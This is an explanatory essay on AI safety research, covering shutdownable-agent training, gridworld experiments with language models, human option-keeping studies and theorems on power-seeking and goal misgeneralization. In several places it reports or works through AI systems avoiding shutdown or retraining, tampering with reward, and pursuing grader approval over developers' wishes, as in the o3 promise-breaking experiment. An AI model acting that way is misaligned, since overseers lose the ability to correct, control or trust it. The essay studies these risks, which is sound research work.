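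In the main example, an episode ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The grid has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent can reach the coin worth 2 within four steps, but it needs the extra time to reach the coin worth 3. An agent trained on an ordinary reward learns to press the button almost every time.

To get random choices instead, Thornley and colleagues have the agent repeat the same grid many times and reduce its reward for repeating the same length. The reward for a coin worth c on run i is

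λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number below 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in an episode of this length. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short episode ten times in a row. In the eleventh episode, the reward for choosing short again is multiplied by 0.59 and the reward for choosing long by 1.69.

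The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it can't alternate between the lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible within it. Their trained agents came close to this policy. They pressed the button about half the time, and took the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they had not. They learned this in about as many runs as the ordinary agents needed to learn theirs.

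Dividing by m makes the best short episode and the best long one count equally, but a designer could do this only roughly for a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. They measured the randomness of the agent's choice in bits, where 1 is an even split between two lengths and 0 is no variation. The randomness stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. But a score of 0.5 can mean that the agent chooses one length 89 per cent of the time, which is a strong lean towards the more valuable coin. An agent with a true gap in its preferences would not be swayed by the difference in value.

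These agents learned one grid at a time from a table of positions, so they did not have to generalize. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others with different layouts. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. "Usefulness" in the table is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

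| Agent | Usefulness on new grids | Randomness of length, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| PPO, reward for varying length | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, reward for varying length | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Under the theorem, an agent that follows the best policy gets a perfect usefulness score. The trained agents fell about a quarter short of that on grids they had not seen, a gap that only an experiment could have measured. They also did better than the ordinary agents, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. Their explanation is that random choices keep the network from fitting the training grids too closely, which is consistent with the ordinary agents doing better on those grids. Another possibility is that short episodes are easier. An agent that often chooses them has fewer steps in which to go wrong, and the measure compares it only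 with the best short episode.

The usefulness measure can also miss a loss of reward. In one grid, the agent can get a coin worth 2 in a short episode or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent that has learned the grid collects 4 every time. An agent that chooses between the short and long episodes with equal probability collects 3 on average, a quarter less, but both get the maximum usefulness score. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and doubts that anyone has yet shown the danger to be large enough to justify them.

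Thornley and colleagues would reply that the agent chooses randomly only in the training grids, where it controls exactly how long an episode lasts. In the wider world, it would face only probabilities of being switched off. They expect it to act there like a person who gets on with their work, certain that nothing they do can change when they will die. They argue that an agent content to leave the length to chance would be foolish to give anything up to change the odds.

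The coin grids don't test that step, because pressing the button always has the same effect. The later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* tests it with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training them to choose between lengths at random, the researchers gave them a new option, which made an early shutdown less likely but lowered the score for every length of episode. Before the training, Qwen took this option with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Afterwards the figures were 0.30 and 0.23. The theory predicts a probability of zero, so the training moved both models only part of the way there. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when doing so would have raised its score for every length, which the theory does not call for.

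## Experiments with language models and with people

An optimal policy depends only on the map, the rewards and γ, and a program such as A2C starts training on a grid with no other experience. Language models and people bring habits they learned elsewhere. A language model's training text describes many games in which the player needs a key, and people know that jobs and houses don't stay available forever. If a model or a person makes a detour for a key or an open door, these habits may be part of the reason.

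### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. They wrote each grid as text, with one symbol per cell, and the model chose one move at a time. It could see the whole grid, so it didn't need to explore, and the researchers could check every move against the shortest paths to the goal.

On plain grids, about 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal when the grid was seven cells wide, and 79 per cent when it was fifteen wide. The model was also less accurate on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

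The researchers then added keys, which the model picked up by walking onto them.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| A key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

In the grids that required the key, the model fetched it every time, and nearly 99 per cent of its moves were optimal. The key had no use in the other grids.

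On the grid with no door, only about 3 per cent of the model's moves were non-optimal, and three quarters of those went towards the key. This is weak evidence that the key attracted the model, because it rests on few moves. Nearly every step on a grid also brings the agent either closer to the key or further from it, so a model that ignored the key would still often step towards it by chance.

The two-route grid seems a better test, because the key is the only obvious difference between the routes. If the model chose its route at random, the chance of it picking up the key in 67 or more of 100 runs would be less than one in a thousand. But the model might favour that route even without the key. Counting how often it takes the same route on the grids without a key would show whether it does. The main results instead give the average overlap between the moves in each pair of runs, which was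 66 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs on an identical grid would overlap.

Arghal and colleagues also note that the model reached the goal slightly less often when there was a key. The difference is four percentage points in about a hundred pairs of runs, which could easily be chance, and the share of optimal moves rose from 74.3 to 76 per cent when there was a key.

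It seems that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association when keys have no use in the task. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explain the symbols for keys and doors, and a careful reader might conclude that a key is there for a reason.

### Reading the model's map

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each cell of a plain grid as agent, goal, wall or empty. The best probe was right for about 70 to 76 per cent of cells. It placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it was worse at finding walls.

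After the model had reasoned about its next move, the probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy of another probe, which predicted the next move, rose from about 42 to 66 per cent. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the immediate choice.

Arghal and colleagues also found that, on average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid decoded by the probe. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

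Some of these matches must be luck. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal, so even a random map would make about half of the model's mistakes look correct. In mazes with no circular paths, where there is usually only one right move, the figure was 37 per cent. Altering the model's activity at single layers failed to change its behaviour, so it is unclear how much the model used the information that the probes read.

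The probes had no category for keys, so they can't show whether a model that walks to a useless key represents it as a goal, a tool it might need, or something else. To test the first possibility, one could run the goal probe on a grid with a useless key and check whether it marks the key's cell as a second goal.

### Representing the better move and making the worse one

A model may also have the right information and fail to act on it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five-by-five grids. This time the model saw only the four cells next to it, but it kept a record of the cells it had already seen and had 24 steps to reach the goal.

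GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 55 per cent of the maps, the larger Qwen model on 58 per cent and the smaller one on 13 per cent. The models often went back and forth between the same two cells, and the smaller Qwen model did so in 81 per cent of its runs.

Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to estimate the value of each of the four moves. They defined a move's value by the length of the shortest remaining path, treating cells the model had not yet seen as open. They then compared the probe's highest-valued move with the model's preferred move. Depending on the model, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34 to 58 per cent of situations, while the reverse happened in less than 2 per cent. The probe also did well when a known obstacle forced a detour, so it was not just picking the move that pointed towards the goal.

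A sceptic could say that the model represented the walls but not the values of moves, and that the probe computed those values. Luo and colleagues found that the model's record of the map was itself easy to read from its activity, and on a map of 25 cells a trained probe might be able to combine the positions of the walls into a rough estimate of distance.

Their second experiment partly answers this. They measured how the model's activity changed when a cell switched from open to blocked, and related this to the change in the value of each move. They then added the matching pattern of activity while the model was choosing, to favour the move the probe ranked highest. On a hundred new maps, the success rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent for the smaller Qwen model, from 59 to 68 for the larger one and from 58 to 64 for GPT-OSS-20B. Simply pushing the activity in the direction the probe used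 for reading had little consistent effect. The system also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move, which may explain part of the improvement.

A similar gap appeared in a simulated online shop, where three models had to choose which products to click on. All three ranked the better product higher internally but preferred the worse one in about 40 per cent of comparisons.

In the hallway, such a gap would mislead anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its position. A model might correctly represent east as the better choice but go west anyway and stay in A forever. On Luo and colleagues' grids, by contrast, a model can often recover from a wrong move if it has steps left.

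Arghal and colleagues had also planned to use partly hidden grids, but dropped them after early trials. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model of late 2025, avoided the walls but also backtracked needlessly, and its reasoning was mostly about its current position and largely left out its earlier moves. Models have improved a lot since then, so these trials don't show what the best current models can do.

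These grids show whether a model can find and use a means to a single goal. None of them made the model give up one good to get another, so a model could do perfectly on them and still handle the choice between A, B and C badly.

### Paying to keep doors open

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) gave people a computer game that comes closer to the hallway. The screen showed three doors. Clicking a door took the player into its room, where each further click paid a small random amount of money. Players had 100 clicks, so each change of room cost them one click's pay.

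For half of the players, the doors were always available. For the others, each click shrank the two doors they were not using by a fifteenth of their original width. One click on a shrunken door restored it, but a door left unclicked for 15 clicks disappeared for the rest of the game, so players could lose an option irreversibly by staying elsewhere.

In the first experiment, with 157 players, every room paid 3 cents per click on average. Players changed rooms 7.5 times on average if the doors were permanent and 16.7 times if they could vanish. A player has to change rooms about every seven clicks, or some 14 times in a game, to keep all three doors open throughout, so the average player with vanishing doors switched often enough to do this. Staying in one room would have earned about three dollars. Players earned 8 per cent less than that with permanent doors and 14 per cent less with vanishing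 ones.

This does not yet show a mistake. The players didn't know that the rooms paid the same, and an open door has option value while the player is still learning which room is best. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore gave some players a practice game and told others that all three rooms had the same average. (They did not say which room had the steadier payments, so a player who cared about risk still had something to find out.)

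Players with this information switched less overall, but vanishing doors still increased switching by a similar amount. Players stopped visiting their least favourite room after about 10 of the 50 clicks when doors were permanent, but kept returning to it until about click 27 when doors could vanish. Some players entered a room, clicked once and went straight back, which taught them little but kept the door open. This was rare in both groups, but about five times as common when doors could vanish.

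A third experiment charged players 3 cents for each change of room, in case they had overlooked the cost of a lost click. Vanishing doors again more than doubled the number of switches, from 5.4 to 13.3. Shin and Ariely list the average pay as 10 cents per click, so the fee seems to have raised the cost of switching by less than a third, although they say it doubled the cost. The experiment shows that players will pay a visible fee, but it isn't a strong test of whether a high fee would stop them.

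The last experiment was meant to separate a wish to stay flexible from a dislike of losing things. Some players could bring back a vanished door at any time by clicking on a box, either free or for a fee of 6 or 30 cents. The rooms now paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average.

| Version of the game | Average changes of room |
|---|---|
| Doors never vanish | 6.1 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Vanished doors return free | 10.4 |
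| Vanished doors return for 6 cents | 13.0 |
| Vanished doors return for 30 cents | 12.1 |

A player who can bring a door back for free loses nothing when it disappears, so a player who only wanted flexibility should have behaved as if the doors were permanent. Instead, players in this version switched significantly more than those with permanent doors, and about as much as those who could lose a door for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that players dislike the disappearance itself. The experiment divided 91 people among five versions, too few to detect small differences between them, so a wish for flexibility may also play some part.

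### When holding on makes sense

Later researchers found the same effect but were less sure that it was irrational. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave players nine doors and 300 clicks. Players still had four to six doors open at the end when all the rooms gave the same number of points on average, but only one to three when the rooms averaged 1, 3 or 5 points. People seem to let doors close once they see that other rooms are better. Each version had only eight players, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

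In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) varied what players expected. In their game, 63 students visited three casinos. Players heard a rumour that the slot machines in one casino paid more the longer a player stayed, those in another paid less, and those in the third did not change. In fact, staying at a machine made no difference in any casino. In the casino with the supposedly stable machines, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was much larger where players expected the machines to get worse, which is sensible because those players expected to need somewhere else to go soon.

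The threat also increased switching, though by less, when players expected the machines to improve. Neth and colleagues suggest that even this might be reasonable, since outside the laboratory nobody can be certain a good option will stay good. That is a reason for the habit in general, but not in a game whose rules the players know. It also doesn't explain why Shin and Ariely's players worked to save doors they could get back for free.

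The largest of these studies compared people with a learning program. In *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018) had 700 people online choose repeatedly among six options. Each click earned points immediately, so switching carried no separate penalty, but a player could lose points by choosing a poor option to keep it available. In some versions, the average rewards drifted over time.

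When options were permanent, people's choices closely matched the program's. When unused options vanished after 15 clicks, people typically finished with three or four options and the program with one or two. In the first of two experiments, the share of clicks on the two best options near the end fell from 96 to 82 per cent in the version without drift. Players kept fewer options in their second and third games, but still more than the program.

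Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the program isn't a standard for how many options a player should keep, because it doesn't take into account that options can vanish. The timing of people's choices is more revealing. People's tendency to choose an option, compared with the program's, rose steadily as the option's counter ran down, even between 15 and 11 clicks, when there was still plenty of time to save it. A player who only wanted to avoid losing the option could wait until much later. Navarro and colleagues think people may treat the counter as a growing danger, as they would many real threats. They also suggest that people who know they plan poorly may keep spare options as a precaution.

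### Choosing what leads to more

In the door game, people protected options they already had. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied how people acquire new ones, using 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players begin with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make others, such as lava from fire and earth. The game has 720 elements, but only about 1 in 75 of the possible combinations produces anything.

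Brändle and colleagues measured an element's empowerment by the number of other elements it can help make. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. This count is simpler than the empowerment measure for grids. Players can't look up these numbers, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate from the elements' names what a combination would probably produce.

Players favoured combinations with high estimated empowerment, which predicted their choices better than a preference for seldom-used elements did. They were also more likely to continue playing after finding an element that led to many others. Some of this could reflect a wish to find combinations that work. When the researchers compared successful combinations only with each other, and failures only with each other, the effect of empowerment was much smaller but did not disappear.

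They then built two versions of a related game with the same recipes. One kept the familiar names and pictures, while the other scrambled the pictures and used made-up names such as "vode" and "snay". About a hundred people played each version. Empowerment again predicted people's choices in the familiar version, but the researchers found no sign that people preferred empowering elements in the scrambled one. Players of the scrambled version also found only 28 elements on average, compared with 89 in the familiar version.

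This result could mean that people want options in general but need familiar names to recognize which elements will provide them, or that they are simply drawn to things like "human" because such things are interesting. Scrambling the names removes both the knowledge and the attraction. To separate the two, one could keep the scrambled names but tell players how many combinations each element allows. If people then chose "vode" because it led to 83 other elements, attraction to a familiar name could not explain the choice.

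The preference for empowering elements shows that people look for useful means, but not that they value options beyond their use. If players want to discover as many elements as possible, an element that leads to 83 others is a good means to that end, like the key to B's door. Players in the two experimental versions even received money for new elements. The game also has no one-way doors that close anything off, because players never lose an element.

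Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, gave the original game to four language models from 2024. In 500 attempts, GPT-4o found 35 elements on average, two Llama models found 25 and 9, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, found 177. People found 42 in up to 500 attempts, but they were playing for fun and most stopped long before 500, so the comparison favours the models.

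Empowerment had almost no influence on the choices of GPT-4o and the Llama models, but it influenced o1's choices more than people's. In the larger Llama model, Pan and colleagues found activity related to empowerment only in one of the last layers, while the early layers already contained information that predicted the model's choice. They conclude that the model decides too early. This can't be the whole explanation, because switching off the late activity reduced the influence of empowerment even further, so that activity had some effect on the choice.

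The names are a problem here too, because *Little Alchemy 2* came out in 2017 and o1 may have learned some of its recipes from text on the internet. The scrambled version would show how much of its success came from exploring rather than remembering.

### Telling the causes apart

A model that walks towards a useless key resembles a player who spends clicks on a useless door, but the causes may differ. The model may be responding to the word "key". The players in Shin and Ariely's game visited the same doors less than half as often when the doors could not vanish, so they were apparently responding to the threat of losing them.

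A liking for choice itself would produce similar behaviour. Shin and Ariely cite a 1975 study by the psychologist A. Charles Catania as evidence that even pigeons like flexibility. An experimenter could test for this in the hallway by having the west door lead to an empty room with one further door, and the east door to an empty room with two. All three further doors would lead to identical goods, each one step away. The room with two further doors would offer no more reward and no useful information, so someone who regularly chose it, even after the experimenter swapped the sides, would seem to like having a choice.

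The subject would also have to be sure that the doors work. If each inner door had an independent 5 per cent chance of being jammed, the agent would reach a good 95 per cent of the time by going west and 99.75 per cent of the time by going east. Similarly, a pigeon that has learned that any food source can fail might prefer two sources to one even if it doesn't like having a choice.

The next table sets out what should happen to a subject's interest in a useless key or door under three explanations.

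| Change to the task | The subject expects to need it | The name or picture attracts | The subject dislikes losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a neutral name and explain what the item does | No change | Falls | No change |
| Convince the subject that it has no use | Falls | No change | No change |
| Let the subject recover it free at any time | Falls | No change | No change |
| Make it vanish unless the subject acts | Rises | No change | Rises |

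Shin and Ariely made versions of the last three changes, and their results best fit a dislike of loss. Brändle and colleagues changed the names but did not explain what the renamed elements could do. Arghal and colleagues compared grids with and without a key, which can show that the key matters but not why. Researchers could easily give a language model the same grid with the key renamed "Z", and then again with a plain statement that nothing on the map is locked. Mirroring each grid would test whether the model tends to take one side. If the model still preferred the route with Z after these changes, neither the word "key" nor an expectation of using it would be likely to explain the preference.

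To compare the strength of these attractions, an experimenter would also need to vary how much the subject must give up to satisfy them. One could move the key away from the shortest route one step at a time and record when the subject stops fetching it. In the two-route grid, fetching the key took no extra steps, so even a very weak attraction could have decided the model's route. In Shin and Ariely's experiment, by contrast, players with vanishing doors lost 6 per cent more of the possible earnings than players whose doors stayed open.

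## From solved maps to real agents: where the models mislead

The hallway is easy to solve because it leaves out much of what makes real choices hard. These omissions skew its lessons in different directions, so no single correction fixes them all.

### What the hallway leaves out

The agent in the hallway has a complete and correct map, which Turner lists among the assumptions of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. A real agent has to act on the map it believes in. With uniform random rewards and γ near 1, east is optimal for two thirds of goals. An agent that doesn't know C exists goes east for only half of goals, and one that wrongly believes in a third room behind the antechamber goes east for three quarters. An observer who counts the real doors can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the agent goes east. The hallway also understates what a real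 agent gains by looking before it commits itself, because an agent with a perfect map has nothing to learn on the way.

Few real choices are completely irreversible. With rewards of 0.6 in A and 0.8 in B, an agent with γ = 0.99 that enters A by mistake loses 19.2 in discounted reward. If it could walk back out without penalty, it would lose only about 1. The hallway therefore exaggerates the loss from most mistakes, especially for patient agents. It also makes mistakes too easy to foresee, because the map marks the point of commitment with a door. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, nobody could tell beforehand which purchase would lock the market into one technology.

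C's door also stays open without upkeep, which real options usually need. Leaving out upkeep makes keeping options open look better than it is. Suppose a patient agent will learn all the rewards before it chooses, and each door behind the antechamber permanently lowers its reward by 0.02 per step. The best of n rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), so a sixth door adds 0.024 and a seventh adds only 0.018. The agent should therefore keep six doors.

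Turner's models treat shutdown as one more cell with a random reward that the agent collects forever. If a third door at the start leads to such a cell, a patient agent prefers it to A, B and C for a quarter of goals. But an agent that someone has switched off presumably collects nothing. If being off is worth 0 and the rooms' rewards run from 0 to 1, practically no goal favours it. If they run from −1 to 1, being off is best whenever all three rooms are negative, which is true of one goal in eight. If they run from −1 to 0, it is always best. Adding the same amount to every room's reward never changes which room is best, but it can change whether the agent wants to continue at all. Drawing shutdown as a room hides this, and the error can go either way. (How many states to draw for it is a further problem, which Dreamland raised.)

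Operators may also switch a program off to change it and restart it. That can't happen in the hallway, because the agent isn't part of the map and nothing in the rooms can alter its goal. Suppose people in the antechamber might retrain the agent to want C instead of B. Judged by its present goal, with γ = 0.9, going east is worth the equivalent of 0.72 per step if they leave it alone and 0.27 if they retrain it. The agent should choose A, which is worth 0.6, if it puts the chance of retraining above about 27 per cent. The map may therefore make the agent look safer than it is, because it omits both this reason to avoid people and the possibility that an agent that is part of its world could tamper with the device that records its reward.

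Nobody else in the hallway can open or close doors. Even in Turner's tic-tac-toe example, the opponent's replies are a fixed part of the rules. Suppose instead that a rival waits in the antechamber and locks whichever of B and C the agent prefers. Going east now leads to the worse of the two, which beats A for only a third of goals, so most goals now favor A. The hallway therefore overstates the value of options that others will contest. It also leaves out the chance that a friend will let the agent out of A, which would make a wrong first step less harmful.

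### A reward is not yet a goal

A map with all of these features could still mislead about trained agents, because the hallway calculations treat reward as the agent's goal, while a training algorithm uses it to adjust the agent.

In policy-gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms, the agent is a network that assigns a probability to each available move. After each batch of runs, the algorithm changes the network so that moves followed by more reward than usual become more probable. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it at all.

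Suppose an untrained agent goes east in one run out of a thousand. There is about a 90 per cent chance that it never goes east in a hundred training runs. In that case, B's reward plays no part in training, so raising it from 0.8 to 1,000 would not change the trained agent. The backward calculation starts from B, so a large reward there always affects the choice at the start.

Even an agent that has learned to reach B every time may just be going east, or heading for doors of a certain colour, rather than seeking B's reward. All three habits earn the same reward on the training map, so the reward doesn't favour one over another.

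Turner came to call the early result practically irrelevant to alignment because training an agent with a reward function may not produce the optimal policy for that function, and the trained agent may not have the function as its goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how an agent can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. The researchers trained agents on *CoinRun*, a video game in which the only reward was for a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

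The agents had two parts, an actor that picks moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, away from the positions the critic valued most. In the hallway, running right always leads to both the wall the critic valued and the coin that earned the reward.

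Turner's argument covers only methods that adjust a policy from experience. A program that searches ahead using an explicit reward function does optimize that function, and critics complain that readers have stretched the argument to cover such programs. Language models are also a difficult case because they have read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. They can think about rewards from the start, and training can then strengthen those thoughts. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original argument did not account for this.

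The best evidence that it happens comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took copies of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two versions of each copy on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both versions then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and completing the work.

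| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the documents had covered only the grader, rather than setting it against the leadership, a model might have followed the grader's taste as a clue to what people want. The late model sided with the grader even though it had learned that its developers wanted the opposite, so the grader's approval seems to have become one of its goals. This tendency grew during training, which fits Turner's point that rewards shape an agent's goals without automatically becoming them. But the result counts against treating the pursuit of reward as a remote possibility.

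The test does not show why the model seeks approval. It may value approval for its own sake, or it may use approval to avoid modification and keep its options for later, as an agent in a gridworld might by staying in an antechamber. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because they produce the same behavior as long as a grader is present.

### Agents that training can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* defines retargetability precisely, without assuming that agents optimize their reward.

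Let f(X | θ) be the probability that a decision process ends in the set of outcomes X when its settings are θ. In the hallway, θ favours west if f({A} | θ) is greater than f({B, C} | θ), and east if it is smaller. The process is retargetable from west to east if a single rearrangement of the settings turns every θ that favours west into one that favours east. Then, among all the rearrangements of any θ, at least as many favour east as west. If n rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same θ, at least n times as many favour east. An agent that always enters its best room has two such rearrangements, swapping A's reward with B's and swapping A's with C's.

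The settings need not involve goals. In one example, a process with no goals receives a number from 1 to 6. It picks the smaller set of outcomes if the number is 1 and the larger set otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes which set it picks, so five of the six settings lead it to pick the larger set.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to training in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which an agent stopped at the top of a ladder. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for the items it holds at the end, with a different positive reward for each type. The first room has a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can redirect it. If an algorithm that can explore three more rooms trains an agent to stay in the first, the key must carry a higher reward than the sword, so swapping the two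 rewards sends the agent out. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

The effect of the settings depends on whether they redirect the agent's moves or its final outcomes. Suppose the agent has five possible first moves and will die unless it goes down the ladder. For most settings, a process that is retargetable over moves favours one of the four fatal moves, but a process that is retargetable over final outcomes favours survival, because most outcomes require the agent to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability over moves is less worrying and also less useful in practice.

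This closes part of the gap. The learner that almost never tries the east door is not retargetable, so the theorem rightly doesn't apply to it. But the theorem still relies on counting settings, so the objection that designers don't choose settings at random applies here too. Turner and Tadepalli also don't see how to apply their main theorem to worlds with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

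### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives the agent a goal. They call a goal training-compatible if all of the trained agent's actions in the training situations are optimal for that goal. In *CoinRun*, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both training-compatible goals. They then assume that the agent's actual goal is drawn at random from the compatible ones.

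An agent trained in the hallway, where it always goes to B, might then enter an unfamiliar lobby with four doors. One leads to shutdown, which gives its reward once. The other three lead to rooms where the agent can stay and keep collecting rewards. The rewards behind the four doors played no part in training, so swapping them turns one goal compatible with training into another. If a goal favours shutdown, shutdown has a larger reward than any room, and swapping its reward with any room's gives a goal that avoids shutdown. At least three quarters of compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown. With n rooms and a high enough γ, the bound is n/(n + 1).

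The true share of goals for which shutdown is best depends heavily on whether rewards can be negative, and the theorem assumes they cannot. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is best for only one goal in 4,000. If rewards run from −1 to 1, shutdown is best for about one goal in eight. If they run from −1 to 0, it is best for 86 per cent of goals, because staying in any room keeps adding negative reward.

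Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any place it knew in training. Their argument also seems to need the reverse, that the agent couldn't get to the new situation from any of those places. Suppose the antechamber had a door to the lobby that the agent never used in training. A goal that ranks one of the new rooms far above B is then incompatible, because an agent with that goal would have used the door. Some of the swaps therefore produce incompatible goals, and the bound can fail. *CoinRun* avoids this problem because nothing the agent does can move the coin.

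The assumption of a random draw is harder to defend. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained from different random starting points made the same mistake, which suggests that learning algorithms favour some compatible goals over others.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these preferences systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes it had never seen. The agents chose fairly consistently, and a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two an agent would pick more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. Shape tended to matter more than colour.

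The order of training also mattered. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order could significantly change an agent's final preferences. Training is thus itself path dependent. Two agents can receive the same rewards in a different order and end up with different preferences, and an observer who knows only the reward functions can't tell them apart.

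### A means learned as an end

The clearest case of a means becoming an end comes from another experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Their agents moved through mazes with keys and chests. Each key could open just one chest, and the agents earned rewards only by opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

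The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although this only delayed the reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the corner of the screen, where the game displays the keys the player already holds. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agents encountered keys more often than rewards.

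The agents in the maze learned to treat the means as an end even though their reward function was correct. Marklund and colleagues describe a different problem, in which the reward function itself is wrong. For example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables for her health and concludes that she enjoys them.

More varied training might have prevented the mistake. In *CoinRun*, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may otherwise fail to correct an agent. Suppose one training maze in a hundred has spare keys, and a key-collector loses at most 1 there and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score may leave the agent unchanged. The paper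 proposes an adversary that keeps choosing the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. Here it would pick only mazes with spare keys, where the loss would exceed the 0.02 margin.

The method provably removes the problem under ideal conditions. In grid experiments, existing versions did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. Designers must also be able to produce the revealing mazes and reward the agent correctly in them.

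Thorstad accepts that a simple agent can come to value keys for their own sake, but doubts that a language model would. A model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, as GPT-4o did when he asked. He expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments.

A model that can explain a mistake may still make it. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested seemed drawn to useless keys, though the evidence was weak. The o3 experiment is a more serious challenge. To a designer, the grader's approval is only a means of getting good work, much as a key is a means of opening a chest. The late model pursued that approval even when its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict, and more training had made the problem worse. But this run had no safety training, and the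 stakes were broken promises in coding tasks. These results don't refute Thorstad's larger claim that no known example comes close to the degree of misdirection a catastrophe would require.

### Whether demonstrations teach anything

In a 2022 online discussion, one critic advised people to stop working on AI safety gridworlds. The critic argued that if a grid is simple enough to understand, anyone can work out what will happen without running the program. Someone who wants to explain why an agent might disable its off-switch can just describe the map. The critic also thought that grids can show the problem but not the solution, because they can't include detailed human feedback or a rich model of the world.

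Another participant replied that a method that fails on a grid can't be trusted anywhere else. Leike and colleagues gave a similar reason for building their grids in 2017. The critic's side answered that a real solution may need things a grid can't provide, such as a detailed channel between people and the agent.

The complaint about foresight is right for some of the experiments. Nobody needed to train an agent to find out that 45 points beat 43 in the box grid. But it is harder to predict what a particular program will learn on a map than to work out what is optimal there. Nobody could have predicted from the map of the island grid how often the programs would enter the water before they learned to avoid it, or from the rules of *CoinRun* that the actor and the critic would learn different things. We can learn about learning algorithms from such demonstrations, provided that someone compares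 the result with the calculated optimum.

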